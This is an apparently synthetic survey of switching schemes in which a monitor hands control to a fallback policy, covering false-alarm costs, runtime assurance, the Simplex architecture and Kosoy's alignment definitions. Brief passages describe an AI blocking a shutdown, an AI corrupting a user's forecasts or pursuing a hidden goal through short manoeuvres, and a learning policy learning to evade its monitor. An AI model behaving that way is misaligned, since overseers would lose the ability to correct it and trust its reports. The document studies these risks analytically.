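# Switching to a fallback policy after a suspicious history, and what false alarms cost

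## What a switching scheme consists of

A switching scheme controls an agent, such as a robot or a program, with two decision rules. The first rule is in charge at the start. A monitor tracks the agent's observations and actions, and when the record looks bad enough, it raises an alarm and the second rule takes over. People build such schemes because the rule that performs best in ordinary conditions often comes with no guarantee about how it will behave in unusual ones. Control engineers call their version runtime assurance. Related schemes appear in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), bandit theory (repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs), sequential statistics (tests that run while the data arrive) and theoretical work on AI alignment. Researchers in all these fields want to know how switching affects the agent's expected return and how much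 harm unnecessary alarms do.

### A delivery robot with two controllers

A robot that carries food along city pavements might use a neural network, trained on recordings of human drivers, to turn camera images directly into speed and steering commands. The network is quick and usually drives well, but a smeared lens can make it drive badly. The robot also has a conventional planner, which follows a stored map, measures distances with a laser scanner and drives slowly. A small monitoring program scores how strange the recent camera images are and gives the planner control for the rest of the trip if the score gets too high.

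In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of controller by simulating a commercial delivery robot on busy pavements. Each of seven controllers made 100 deliveries of popcorn. The best learned controller, CANVAS, delivered on time and without spilling in 70% of runs. Nav2, a classical planner with a laser scanner, did so in 43% or 46%, depending on how it estimated its position. The planner wasn't safer either. A human had to recover the robot in 22% to 33% of its runs, against 20% for CANVAS. The planner was tuned to keep up speed, so it swerved around pedestrians instead of braking. A conventional design therefore doesn't guarantee a good fallback. These are averages over whole trips, though, and a fallback only has to drive from the moment an alarm goes off, which may be when the learned controller is at its worst.

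### Policies, returns and continuation values

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. At each step the robot receives an observation, takes an action and collects a *reward* $r_t$, a number that scores the step, such as +10 for an on-time delivery or −40 for a collision. The *history* $h_t$ is all the observations and actions up to step $t$. A *policy* is a rule that maps every history to the next action or to a probability for each possible action.

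A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$. The *return* of a run is the weighted sum of its rewards, and the *expected return* of a policy is the average of that sum over everything chance may do. A switching scheme has to compare policies in the middle of a run, and for that one needs the *continuation value*, the expected future return from a given history if policy $\pi$ acts from there on:

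$$V^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h_t,\ \pi\right].$$

The expectation is over everything the history leaves uncertain. If ten blurred images are consistent with both fog and a smeared lens, $V^\pi(h_t)$ averages over the two, weighting each by its probability given those images.

The optimal continuation value $V^*(h)$ is the least upper bound of $V^\pi(h)$ over all policies. An *optimal policy* attains this value at every history, but such a policy may not exist. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that, for switching policies in particular, it may be possible to approach the bound without attaining it. An optimal policy does exist when there are finitely many actions, rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1.

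All of this depends on the reward, which can rank policies in ways its designer would not want. In Kim and colleagues' financial accounts, a controller called NavDP had the smallest loss per run, 15.75 dollars against 28.40 for CANVAS, but it barely moved. It ran out of time in 91% of its runs, never made a delivery on time and earned nothing, but it also hit fewer people and needed fewer repairs. Under that reward, a fallback that simply parks the robot would score very well.

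The parts of the scheme now have exact definitions:

- The *base policy* $\pi$ chooses actions until an alarm. In the example it is the neural network.
- The *fallback policy* $\varphi$ takes over after an alarm. In the example it is the planner.
- The *monitor* reads the history at each step and either stays silent or raises an alarm.
- The *alarm time* $\tau$ is the first step at which the monitor flags the history, with $\tau = \infty$ if it never does.
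- The *switched policy* follows $\pi$ while $t < \tau$ and $\varphi$ from $\tau$ on.

The switched policy and the base policy act identically before the alarm, so their expected returns can differ only because of what $\varphi$ and $\pi$ would earn from the alarm history onward.

The switch here is one-way, so the fallback policy stays in control once it takes over. Some schemes can return control to the original policy. The wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) selects between a learned base policy and a fallback at every step. In *AEGIS* (2026), a stronger robot policy runs only while the monitor keeps flagging the weaker one. One-way switching is easier to reason about because the policy changes at a single history.

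Monitors vary more than the definition suggests. Many compare a score with a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a second model to score the safety of a language model's output, and raise the alarm at the first step where the score falls below a fixed level. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) waits until its failure score has stayed above the threshold for three frames. This prevents one noisy frame from triggering the alarm but delays it slightly. For a delivery robot, *AURA* (2026) shows a model two images, the robot's predicted path and a human operator's reference path, and the model answers yes or no to whether the operator should take over. The operator should take over if the predicted path runs into a pedestrian or makes a wrong turn.

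### What can happen on a run

A run is *bad* if it contains the fault the monitor is meant to catch, and *good* otherwise. For the robot, the fault is a smeared lens. Each run ends in one of four ways.

| | Alarm at some step | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Good run | False alarm (share $f$) | Correct silence (share $1-f$) |
| Bad run | Detection (share $d$) | Missed alarm (share $1-d$) |

The *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the share of good runs in which an alarm is *ever* raised, and the *detection rate* $d$ is the share of bad runs in which one is. Both are rates per run, which are easy to confuse with rates per step. If a monitor errs independently on 1% of steps, a good run of 200 steps has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of at least one false alarm. In a one-way scheme, a single false alarm permanently hands control to the fallback policy.

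A detection can still come too late to be of use. The *detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the alarm. If the alarm comes before the fault on a run that later turns bad, $d$ still counts it as a detection. When researchers cannot date the start of the fault, they need a substitute measure. Schirmer and colleagues label whole outputs as safe or unsafe and measure how much of an unsafe output the model had produced when the alarm came. On mathematical solutions, their simple threshold monitors flagged the wrong ones after about half the text. A more elaborate method flagged more of them but much later, so the detection rate alone would have favoured it.

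Waiting provides better evidence but reduces the chance to act on it. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) describes this tradeoff for aircraft on course to collide. An early alert almost certainly allows an escape but is probably unnecessary. As the aircraft get closer, an alert is more likely to be necessary but less likely to allow an escape, until no manoeuvre would help.

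### Two meanings of "false alarm"

The table defines a false alarm by the absence of a fault. Someone who cares about return may mean something else by the phrase, namely that continuing would have earned more than switching:

$$V^\varphi(h_\tau) < V^\pi(h_\tau).$$

Here, *false alarm* always means an alarm on a good run, and *losing switch* means a switch that satisfies the inequality. The robot example shows how the two differ. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10, a late one 6 and a collision −40, each trip ends in one of these ways, and discounting is negligible.

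On carnival day the lens is clean, but the costumes look strange enough to set off a false alarm. The crowd is also dense, and the network, even working as designed, has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of hitting someone, so its continuation value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$. The planner waits for gaps and arrives late without a collision, for 6, so switching on this false alarm gains one point.

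On another day the lens really is smeared, but the robot is twenty metres from the customer's door on an empty pavement. The network has a 98% chance of arriving on time and a 2% chance of a collision, so continuing is worth $9.8 - 0.8 = 9$. The planner would again arrive late, which is worth 6, so switching loses three points even though the monitor has detected a genuine fault.

An alarm can look unnecessary in hindsight even when switching was the better choice at that history. In nine out of ten carnival trips, the network would have arrived on time without help, so an observer who judged only by those outcomes would count nine unnecessary alarms. Winder and Kuchar likewise define an unnecessary alert as one without which no incident would have occurred. They add that such an alert can cause an incident, as when a driver swerves to avoid a collision that would not have happened and hits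 another car. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) also count by outcomes in *The Intervention Paradox*. They run language-model agents on the same tasks with and without a critic that interrupts them, then compare recoveries, where the agent fails alone but succeeds with the critic, with disruptions, where the reverse happens.

To estimate the inequality itself one has to return to the same history many times. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, do this in simulation, where they can restore a robot arm to a saved state, run it forward repeatedly under different interventions and compare the results. Their good runs are simply the episodes in which the base policy succeeds if left alone, which brings the first meaning closer to the second, but the gap does not close. In one set of 66 failed episodes, 32 contained no saved state from which either carrying on or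 a scripted recovery manoeuvre had an estimated even chance of success. An alarm on those runs would have been correct, and neither response would have been likely to rescue the attempt. (Stopping early might still have saved time.)

Aviation also distinguishes false alarms by cause. In *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a "false alert" is caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, whereas a "nuisance alert" is inappropriate in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. The carnival alarm would be a nuisance alert. The guidance warns that frequent alerts of either kind can reduce a crew's confidence so much that pilots may ignore a real one. A continuation value computed for a single run leaves out this effect.

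The *break-even false-alarm rate* $f^*$ is the value of $f$ at which acting on alarms neither raises nor lowers expected return. It depends on how common bad runs are, how many of them the monitor catches and how early, and how much each switch raises or lowers return.

### What the fallback may be

The loss from a false alarm depends mostly on the fallback policy $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is optimal, then $V^\varphi(h) = V^*(h)$ at every history, so switching to it can never lose value. Hardly anyone has such a policy for a crowded pavement, but one can often compute a policy that is optimal in a *model* estimated from data. Its true value then depends on the *model error* $\varepsilon$, the distance between the estimated and the true probabilities of what follows an action. For example, the robot's planner may be optimal for a street whose pedestrians are a little more predictable than the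 real ones.

A more cautious designer picks the policy with the best worst case over a set of models. The resulting planner might treat every pedestrian as about to step into its path. It does as well as possible if they all do, but usually they don't, and it wastes time.

Other fallbacks are not claimed to earn a high return, and their designers have verified only one property. Malaniya and colleagues assume a controller that provably reaches its goal and stays there, such as a routing rule that completes every delivery regardless of fuel cost. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use landing as the fallback for a delivery drone whose camera system has become unreliable. Landing is safe only in some places, since the drone may come down in a tree or on a road, so they also adjust the normal flight path to keep a safe landing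 spot always within reach. Safety can therefore depend on both policies, with the base policy responsible for avoiding histories that the fallback cannot handle.

Finally, the fallback may be a mentor, usually a person, who takes over or shows the agent what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model the mentor as a fixed policy that may be suboptimal, and judge the agent by how far it falls short of the mentor.

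### Why the fallback does not run all the time

If the fallback were optimal and took no resources to run, the base policy would be unnecessary. In practice, the fallback has one of three drawbacks. First, it may rely on a mentor, whose time is scarce, and Plaut and colleagues require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink towards zero. Companies do not always manage this. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork in which human operators quietly followed supposedly autonomous delivery robots along their whole routes. Second, the fallback may need more computing, which is presumably why *AEGIS* leaves a small model of 450 million parameters in control by default and caps how much of each episode the stronger one may take over. Third, it may achieve a lower return. Landing a drone, for example, stops its deliveries, and a verified fallback tends to be slow or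 wasteful in ordinary conditions, which make up most of the day.

### Five views on when to switch

Opinions differ on when such a switch is worthwhile. One view assumes that the fallback is optimal, so switching to it cannot lower expected return and false alarms are harmless. Many control engineers prefer a fallback that has been proven safe, even if it earns a lower return. A third group, drawing on bandit theory, would trust a favourable assumption at first, keep testing it against the data, and switch to a more cautious method only when a test fails. Others hold that where a mistake may be irreparable, the fallback should be a mentor who can already handle the situation. The last view is that an alarm is justified only if its benefit outweighs the interruption it causes.

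## The view that an optimal fallback makes false alarms harmless

On this view, a designer whose fallback policy is optimal doesn't need to worry about how often the monitor is wrong. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, which show what "harmless" covers and what the result assumes.

### What a switch adds to the expected return

Write $V(\pi)$ for the base policy's expected return from the start of a run, and $V(\text{switched})$ for the switched policy's. To compare them, imagine that the base policy runs alone with the monitor attached but its alarms disconnected, so that the alarm time $\tau$ is only a mark on the record. The return of a run with an alarm splits at that mark:

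$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;=\; \sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^\tau \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{\tau+k}.$$

Both policies act identically before the mark, so the rewards collected there have the same average and cancel when one subtracts. After the mark, the expected future return is $V^\varphi(h_\tau)$ if the fallback takes over and $V^\pi(h_\tau)$ if the base policy carries on. (The monitor decides from the history alone, so the alarm adds no information that the history lacks.) This leaves

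$$V(\text{switched}) - V(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\left(V^\varphi(h_\tau) - V^\pi(h_\tau)\right);\ \tau<\infty\right].$$

The condition after the semicolon means that a run without an alarm contributes zero. The factor $\gamma^\tau$ shrinks the effect of late alarms. In the carnival example, switching gained one point. If that alarm came at step 100 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the gain would be worth about 0.37 points at the start of the trip.

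An optimal fallback has $V^\varphi(h_\tau) = V^*(h_\tau)$, which is never smaller than $V^\pi(h_\tau)$. Every term in the expectation is therefore zero or more, so no alarm, true or false, can lower the expected return below the base policy's. This holds whatever the false-alarm and detection rates are, even if the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm by tossing a coin at every step.

False alarms are harmless with an optimal fallback because an optimal policy can always do what the base policy would have done. If the lens is clean and the network's driving is the best available, an optimal fallback drives just like the network. The result holds even if the fallback is not optimal, as long as it does at least as well as the base policy from every history the monitor flags.

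With an optimal fallback, an earlier alarm is never worse than a later one. If one monitor always raises its alarm no later than another, switching to the fallback at the earlier alarm has value $V^*$. Continuing with the base policy until the later alarm and then switching is also a policy, so its value is at most $V^*$. By this reasoning, the best monitor raises its alarm at step 0, unless the fallback has a drawback that the return doesn't include.

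### What an optimal fallback cannot recover

The identity compares the switched policy with the base policy, which may be a low standard. To see how far the switched policy falls short of the optimum, define the *one-step loss* of an action:

$$\Delta(h_t,a_t) \;=\; V^*(h_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^*(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\right].$$

This is the expected return an agent gives up by taking the action $a_t$, even if it acts optimally afterward. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

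The *performance difference lemma*, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, gives the difference between two policies' values as a sum of such one-step differences along the path of one of them. Applied to the optimum and the base policy, it equates the gap $V^*(h_0) - V(\pi)$ with the expected discounted sum of the base policy's one-step losses. To prove it, write out the sum. The value $\gamma V^*(h_1)$ that the step-0 loss subtracts comes back with a plus sign at step 1, and so on down the line, until only $V^*(h_0)$ minus the collected rewards is left. For the switched policy one stops the sum at the alarm and adds whatever the fallback gives up from there:

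$$V^*(h_0) - V(\text{switched}) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\,\Delta(h_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{loss before the alarm}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\left(V^*(h_\tau)-V^\varphi(h_\tau)\right);\ \tau<\infty\right]}_{\text{shortfall of the fallback}}.$$

In a variation on the carnival-day example, the best route from the depot avoids the parade and is worth 9 points. The network instead turns into the parade street, and from there even the best driver can expect only 7. The alarm goes off and the planner takes over, with an expected score of 6, as before. The switched policy ends up 3 points below the optimum, because it lost 2 points before the alarm and the planner does 1 point worse than the best driver. An optimal fallback would have saved that 1 point, but no fallback could have recovered the other 2, because the robot was already in the parade street.

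Late and missed alarms still reduce return, because losses build up until the alarm. If a fault reduces expected return by at most $c$ points per step, a detection delay of $D$ steps reduces it by at most $cD$. If the monitor misses the fault, the losses continue to the end of the run. Even the loss from a single step may be large, since one steering command can cause a collision. An optimal fallback therefore removes the objection to a sensitive monitor, but it can't prevent the losses that occur before a slow monitor raises the alarm.

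### A thousand runs

Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 are bad. A good run earns 100 if nobody interrupts it, and a bad run earns 0 if the monitor misses the fault. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 bad runs, and the fallback then saves 50 points on each. When a false alarm stops a good run, the fallback earns 80. Without a switch the average return is 99. With the switch, the total over 1,000 runs is

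$$990(1-f)\times 100 + 990f\times 80 + 9\times 50 + 1\times 0,$$

which gives an average of $99.45 - 19.8f$. The switch breaks even when $19.8f = 0.45$, so $f^*$ is about 2.3%.

| False-alarm rate $f$ | Average return if a falsely stopped run earns 80 | Average return if it still earns 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.45 | 99.45 |
| 1% | 99.25 | 99.45 |
| 2.3% | 99.00 | 99.45 |
| 10% | 97.47 | 99.45 |
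| 100% | 79.65 | 99.45 |

If a falsely stopped run still earned 100, false alarms would do no harm. The switch would keep its gain of 0.45 even if the monitor stopped every good run.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of bad runs, $G$ the gain from catching one, and $L$ the loss from stopping a good one. Then

$$f^* = \frac{p\,d\,G}{(1-p)\,L}.$$

Improving the detection rate to catch all 10 bad runs would raise $f^*$ only from 2.3% to 2.5%, whereas reducing the loss per false alarm from 20 points to 5 would raise it to 9.1%. So a designer with a decent monitor and a poor fallback would do better to improve the fallback rather than the monitor. If bad runs were half as common, $f^*$ would fall to about 1.1%.

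A monitor that errs independently at each step can err on only about one step in 8,700 if the chance of any error in a 200-step run must be at most 2.3%.

### Harmless at a history, harmful in hindsight

The figure of 80 describes a fallback that treats every alarm alike, for instance by driving the robot home. An optimal fallback would take into account how likely the fault is given the history. Let that probability be $b$, and suppose the only two options are to carry on as the base policy would or to drive home. Carrying on is worth $100(1-b)$ and driving home is worth $80(1-b) + 50b$, so driving home is better when $b$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. (The break-even rate has the same proportion in it. At $f^*$ the monitor raises 22.5 false alarms for every 9 true ones, so 2 alarms in 7 are true.)

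When $b$ is below 2/7, the optimal fallback carries on, so a false alarm doesn't reduce the return. When $b$ is above 2/7, it drives home, and every good run that triggers the alarm earns 80 instead of 100. As on carnival day, switching is the better choice at that history even if it looks like a mistake in hindsight. The theorem covers only the expected return, so it doesn't rule out losses on good runs.

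### What breaks the result

The obvious weak point is the fallback. One can rewrite the gain at an alarm as the difference between two shortfalls:

$$V^\varphi(h_\tau) - V^\pi(h_\tau) = \left(V^*(h_\tau)-V^\pi(h_\tau)\right) - \left(V^*(h_\tau)-V^\varphi(h_\tau)\right).$$

An alarm lowers expected return only if the fallback has a lower expected return from that history than the base policy. If the fallback's expected return is always within $\eta$ of the optimum, switching lowers expected return by at most $\eta$ times the probability of an alarm, so false alarms do little harm when the fallback is nearly optimal. With a fallback that earned about 99.55 on good runs, the alarm in the example of the thousand runs could stop every good run and still break even.

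But "optimal" is a strict condition here. The fallback must be optimal from the histories the base policy leaves it in. A policy can earn the best return from the depot yet have no sensible rule for a robot hanging half off the kerb, because it would never have driven there. The fallback must also be optimal among policies that can use the whole history. The best planner that uses only a laser scanner may do worse than a network that can detect traffic lights. If the fallback is optimal in an estimated model, how far it falls short of the true optimum depends on the model's error.

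A charge for each switch also breaks the result, even with a perfect fallback. If every switch costs $c$, because someone has to fetch the robot or an operator has to stop other work, the identity becomes

$$V(\text{switched}) - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\left(V^\varphi(h_\tau) - V^\pi(h_\tau) - c\right);\ \tau<\infty\right],$$

and any alarm that gains less than $c$ loses on balance. Take the version of the thousand runs in which a falsely stopped run still earns 100, and charge one point per alarm. The average return is now $99.441 - 0.99f$, and a break-even rate reappears at about 45%. That is far more forgiving than 2.3%, but alarms are no longer free at any price.

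The hardest failure to notice comes from the first step of the derivation, where the rewards before the alarm cancelled. They cancel only if the monitor's presence doesn't change how the run unfolds before the alarm. Suppose the depot staff clean the lenses less often because they know the monitor will catch dirty ones, and bad runs double from 10 to 20 per thousand. The monitor catches 18 of them and never raises a false alarm. The average return is then $(980\times 100 + 18\times 50)/1000 = 98.9$, slightly worse than the 99 the company earned without a monitor. A base policy that is still learning can cause the same problem, since it may come to rely on the fallback or learn to avoid setting off the monitor without driving any better. If $\pi'$ is how the base policy behaves once the monitor is there, the identity needs an extra term, $V(\pi') - V(\pi)$, where $V(\pi')$ is computed for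 the world with the monitor and $V(\pi)$ for the world without it. This term can be positive or negative.

### A switch used only for measurement

A definition can refer to an optimal policy even if nobody has one to run. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, uses such a definition to measure how much damage an AI does while learning. She compares two imagined scenarios that both end in a switch to an optimal policy, and calls the difference between them *S-dangerousness*.

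Kosoy had earlier proposed that an aligned AI should come close to the best expected utility achievable, given the user's values and beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If they are too complex for it, the guarantee is empty, and the AI may be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without knowing enough to avoid one. Kosoy therefore added a second requirement, that the AI should not fail catastrophically in any world that meets a few basic assumptions, such as that the user's beliefs don't change too fast. This requires only that running the AI be no worse than not running it, because no learning algorithm can perform optimally in all those worlds.

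Let $S$ be some event that the AI can observe, and let $\beta$ be a *baseline*, a policy that people already consider fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a human. (The baseline is a standard of comparison. The learning AI is the one in the position of the base policy $\pi$.) Let $\varphi^*$ be the *subjectively optimal* policy, the best one according to the user's preferences and beliefs. Then

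$$D_S(\pi) = V(\beta \text{ until } S,\ \text{then } \varphi^*) - V(\pi \text{ until } S,\ \text{then } \varphi^*).$$

Both courses of events follow the same policy after $S$, so they can differ only in what they earned before $S$ and in the state of the world they left at $S$. If $D_S(\pi)$ is zero or negative, the AI did no worse than the baseline on these two combined. The optimal fallback, which an ordinary switching scheme uses to rescue the run, is used here to measure the value of what the AI has left for others to work with.

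An example shows why the definition needs $S$. Suppose a weak AI manages a fishery for a year, and $S$ is the arrival of a better system at the end of that year. The baseline is to keep the present managers' rules, which would earn 10 that year and leave a stock from which perfect management could later earn 100. The AI instead dredges the spawning grounds, which earns 15 but leaves a stock from which even perfect management could earn only 60. Its S-dangerousness is $(10+100)-(15+60) = 35$.

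Without the switch, each policy would carry on by itself. The present managers don't know how to exploit the spawning grounds, so they would earn only 50 from the healthy stock. The AI would also earn 50 from the damaged stock. The comparison is then 60 for the managers against 65 for the AI, and the AI looks like an improvement because neither would ever have used what the AI destroyed. Kosoy introduced $S$ to catch this case, in which a policy does no harm in the present but permanently removes opportunities that a better AI could have used.

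### Adding up the damage action by action

Kosoy notes that S-dangerousness is an expected sum of *Bellman errors* over the time before $S$. The derivation is the telescoping argument from the performance difference lemma with a different value function. Let $W(h)$ be the expected return from history $h$ if the baseline acts until $S$ and the optimal policy acts afterwards, and let $\sigma$ be the step at which $S$ happens. Then

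$$D_S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t<\sigma}\gamma^t\left(W(h_t) - r_t - \gamma W(h_{t+1})\right)\right].$$

The expected value of each bracket is one Bellman error, the loss from letting the AI choose a single action before the baseline takes over again. In the fishery, the whole 35 comes from the decision to dredge. A Bellman error here can be negative, because the AI may choose a better action than the baseline would have, whereas the one-step loss $\Delta$ was never negative because no action is better than the optimal one.

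This form of the definition also works for users who change their minds in ways that don't amount to learning. Such a user has no single set of preferences for valuing the whole run. Kosoy's extension keeps the sum and evaluates each term by the preferences and beliefs the user holds at that moment.

Her own example is an attempt to shut the AI down, where the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown. The AI could comply, block the shutdown without damaging anything, or do something irreversible to the user. Irreversible harm produces a large Bellman error at once, because the optimal policy cannot undo it later, while blocking produces a small error at every step it continues. An AI with low S-dangerousness could therefore block the shutdown harmlessly for a short time at most before complying. This is weaker than a guarantee of obedience, but it doesn't depend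 on the AI understanding what the user wants.

### Whether such a bound is achievable

An AI that always follows the baseline meets the requirement trivially, since its $S$-dangerousness is exactly zero for every event $S$, but it is useless. The hard part is keeping $S$-dangerousness low for every $S$ while the AI also does something worthwhile.

Kosoy thinks this may be possible because one can test a model of the user without trusting any prior assumptions about them. The test represents the user's beliefs as a table of answers to questions, draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, and checks whether the AI predicts the answers. If the AI gets 300 out of 300 right, one can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1% of questions from that distribution wrong. The AI can then take only actions that this tested knowledge shows to be safe. If it never finds a model that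 predicts the answers, it falls back on the baseline and loses only its usefulness. Kosoy adds that a program nobody understands could even choose the actions, provided that it supplies a formal certificate of safety for each one and that people trust whatever checks the certificates.

But the test covers only questions like those in the sample, and an unusual plan is likely to depend on unusual questions. Kosoy also concedes that the table of answers is an idealisation, since people may answer the same two questions differently depending on the order. She replies that when beliefs are incoherent in this way, any of the equally plausible readings of them should be good enough.

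Kosoy herself raises the more serious doubt in the same discussion. In her scheme, the AI asks the user formal questions and explains them in ordinary language. To guard against misleading explanations, the AI may also have to argue against them, in a kind of debate. If debate is necessary, Kosoy thinks the bound can't be achieved. The AI can establish how the user answers a question, but not, in the worst case, that no rebuttal would change the user's mind. Sampling doesn't help much, because the worst case may depend on one rare argument that no sample contains. The arguments on both sides are informal, and which is right depends on whether an AI can learn what a person believes without also exploring everything that might persuade them otherwise.

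### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a related requirement, the *Hippocratic principle*, in a thread of research notes titled *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. Under this principle, the baseline is the user, and an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy's argument for it is that someone who already has a Hippocratic AI can either run it or keep thinking about other designs, and by the principle, running it is at least as good.

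Let $\upsilon$ stand for a possible *universe*, meaning one hypothesis about the environment and the user's behaviour and values, and let $\zeta$ be the AI's prior probabilities over universes. Let $T$ be an event that is certain to happen sooner or later and at which one measures the outcome. With $V_\upsilon(T)$ for the value of the situation after $T$ from the user's point of view, the requirement is

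$$\text{for all } T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\left[V_\upsilon(T)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}\left[V_\upsilon(T)\right]\right)_+\right] \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number and $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The event $T$ does the work that $S$ did before, but the formula contains no explicit switch to an optimal policy.

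Because of the $(\cdot)_+$, gains in one universe cannot offset losses in another. Suppose the AI considers two universes equally likely, and would improve matters by 20 in one and worsen them by 10 in the other. A plain average gives a gain of 5, so the AI passes. Under the Hippocratic principle, the gain counts as 0 and the loss as 10, so the average harm is 5 and the AI fails unless $\delta$ is at least 5. But the average is taken over the AI's own prior, so harm in a universe the AI considers very unlikely hardly counts, whereas the dangerousness bound was supposed to hold in every world that met the basic assumptions.

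Kosoy sketches a protocol to show that an AI can satisfy the principle and still be useful. The AI and the user share one set of controls, and the AI decides who uses them. The user is working on a task that either succeeds or fails, and keeps reporting how likely success and failure are over time if the user continues alone. The AI could satisfy the principle by always leaving the controls to the user. To do better, it takes over briefly. It considers courses of action the user might plausibly have taken, ranks them by the forecast the user would give afterwards, and picks at random from the best few, a method alignment researchers call *quantilizing*. Then it returns control to the user.

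The random choice limits the danger that the AI will corrupt the forecast, for example by manipulating the user. If the user acting alone would corrupt the forecast with probability $c$, and the AI picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the user's likely actions, the risk rises to at most $c/q$. If $c$ is 0.1% and $q$ is 10%, the risk is at most 1%. Suppose the user alone has a 30% chance of success, and an uncorrupted manoeuvre raises it to 35%. Even if a corrupted forecast always means failure, the chance of success is still above 34%, so the manoeuvre is worthwhile, and the AI can then look for another.

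The manoeuvres have to be short. A user with a hard task probably expects to fail in the end, so over a long manoeuvre most apparent successes might be corrupted forecasts. But users rarely expect to fail within the hour, even on hard tasks, so a better forecast at the end of an hour is probably genuine.

A commenter in the thread objected that the AI could pursue a goal of its own through many short manoeuvres that each look human, and so achieve what no single manoeuvre would allow. Kosoy replied that the AI has no such long-range goal in this protocol, since it chooses each manoeuvre only for the user's forecast at the end of it. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the protocol then depends heavily on the forecasts. The AI estimates $c$ from the user's reported chance of failing soon, so a user who reports 0.1% when the truth is 1% raises the maximum risk per manoeuvre from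 1% to 10%. In the example, the chance of success could then be as low as 31.5%, which would eliminate almost all of the gain.

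## The view that a verified fallback is worth the return it gives up

Many control engineers don't require the fallback to be optimal. They want a proof that it keeps the system out of certain unsafe states, such as collisions, and they accept that it may be slow, burn extra fuel or end the mission. They will therefore make switches that the value identity counts as losses. Their problem has a constraint as well as an objective:

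$$\text{maximise } V(\text{switched}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{the system ever enters an unsafe state}) \le \delta.$$

The alternative of giving crashes a large negative reward and maximising return as usual requires knowing how often the base policy crashes, which testing can't establish for very rare crashes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers in commercial aviation have to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. A proof about a simple controller removes the need for such testing. Because the proof covers only the fallback, the monitor and the switch, engineers can also retrain the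 base policy's neural network without repeating it.

### How the Simplex architecture decides

The best-known scheme of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues devised so that engineers could safely upgrade the software of a control system while it was running. Control engineers call the base policy the *advanced controller* and the fallback the *baseline controller*. Between them sits a switching rule based on the *recoverable region* $R$, a set of states from which the fallback provably keeps the system safe forever. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, require two things of it:

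$$R \cap \text{Unsafe} = \emptyset \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Reach}_\varphi(R) \subseteq R.$$

The region contains no unsafe state, and if the fallback $\varphi$ acts from anywhere in the region, the system never leaves it. In each control cycle, the scheme then does the following:

1. The base policy reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the system to compute every state that this command could lead to by the end of the cycle.
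3. If all those states lie in $R$, the system carries out the command.
4. If any of them lies outside $R$, the system carries out the fallback's command instead.

Safety follows by induction. If the system starts in $R$, it stays in $R$, because accepted commands and the fallback's commands both keep it there. This holds however bad the base policy is.

The monitor has to check the next state as well as the present one, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

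An alarm in this scheme means only that, after one more step, the fallback might no longer be able to guarantee safety. It isn't evidence of a fault in the base policy, which might have braked by itself a moment later. In that case the run was good and the alarm was false.

### Why a cautious region causes needless switches

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a kerb at speed $v$, and the fallback brakes at a constant rate $a$. The robot stops within a distance of $v^2/2a$, so a state at distance $x$ from the kerb is recoverable if $v^2 \le 2ax$. At 1.5 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is about 1.1 metres. If the engineers can prove only half that braking rate, perhaps because the pavement may be wet, the proven stopping distance is 2.25 metres. On dry days, the fallback takes over more than a metre too early, and a base policy that normally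 starts braking 1.5 metres from the kerb sets off a false alarm at every kerb.

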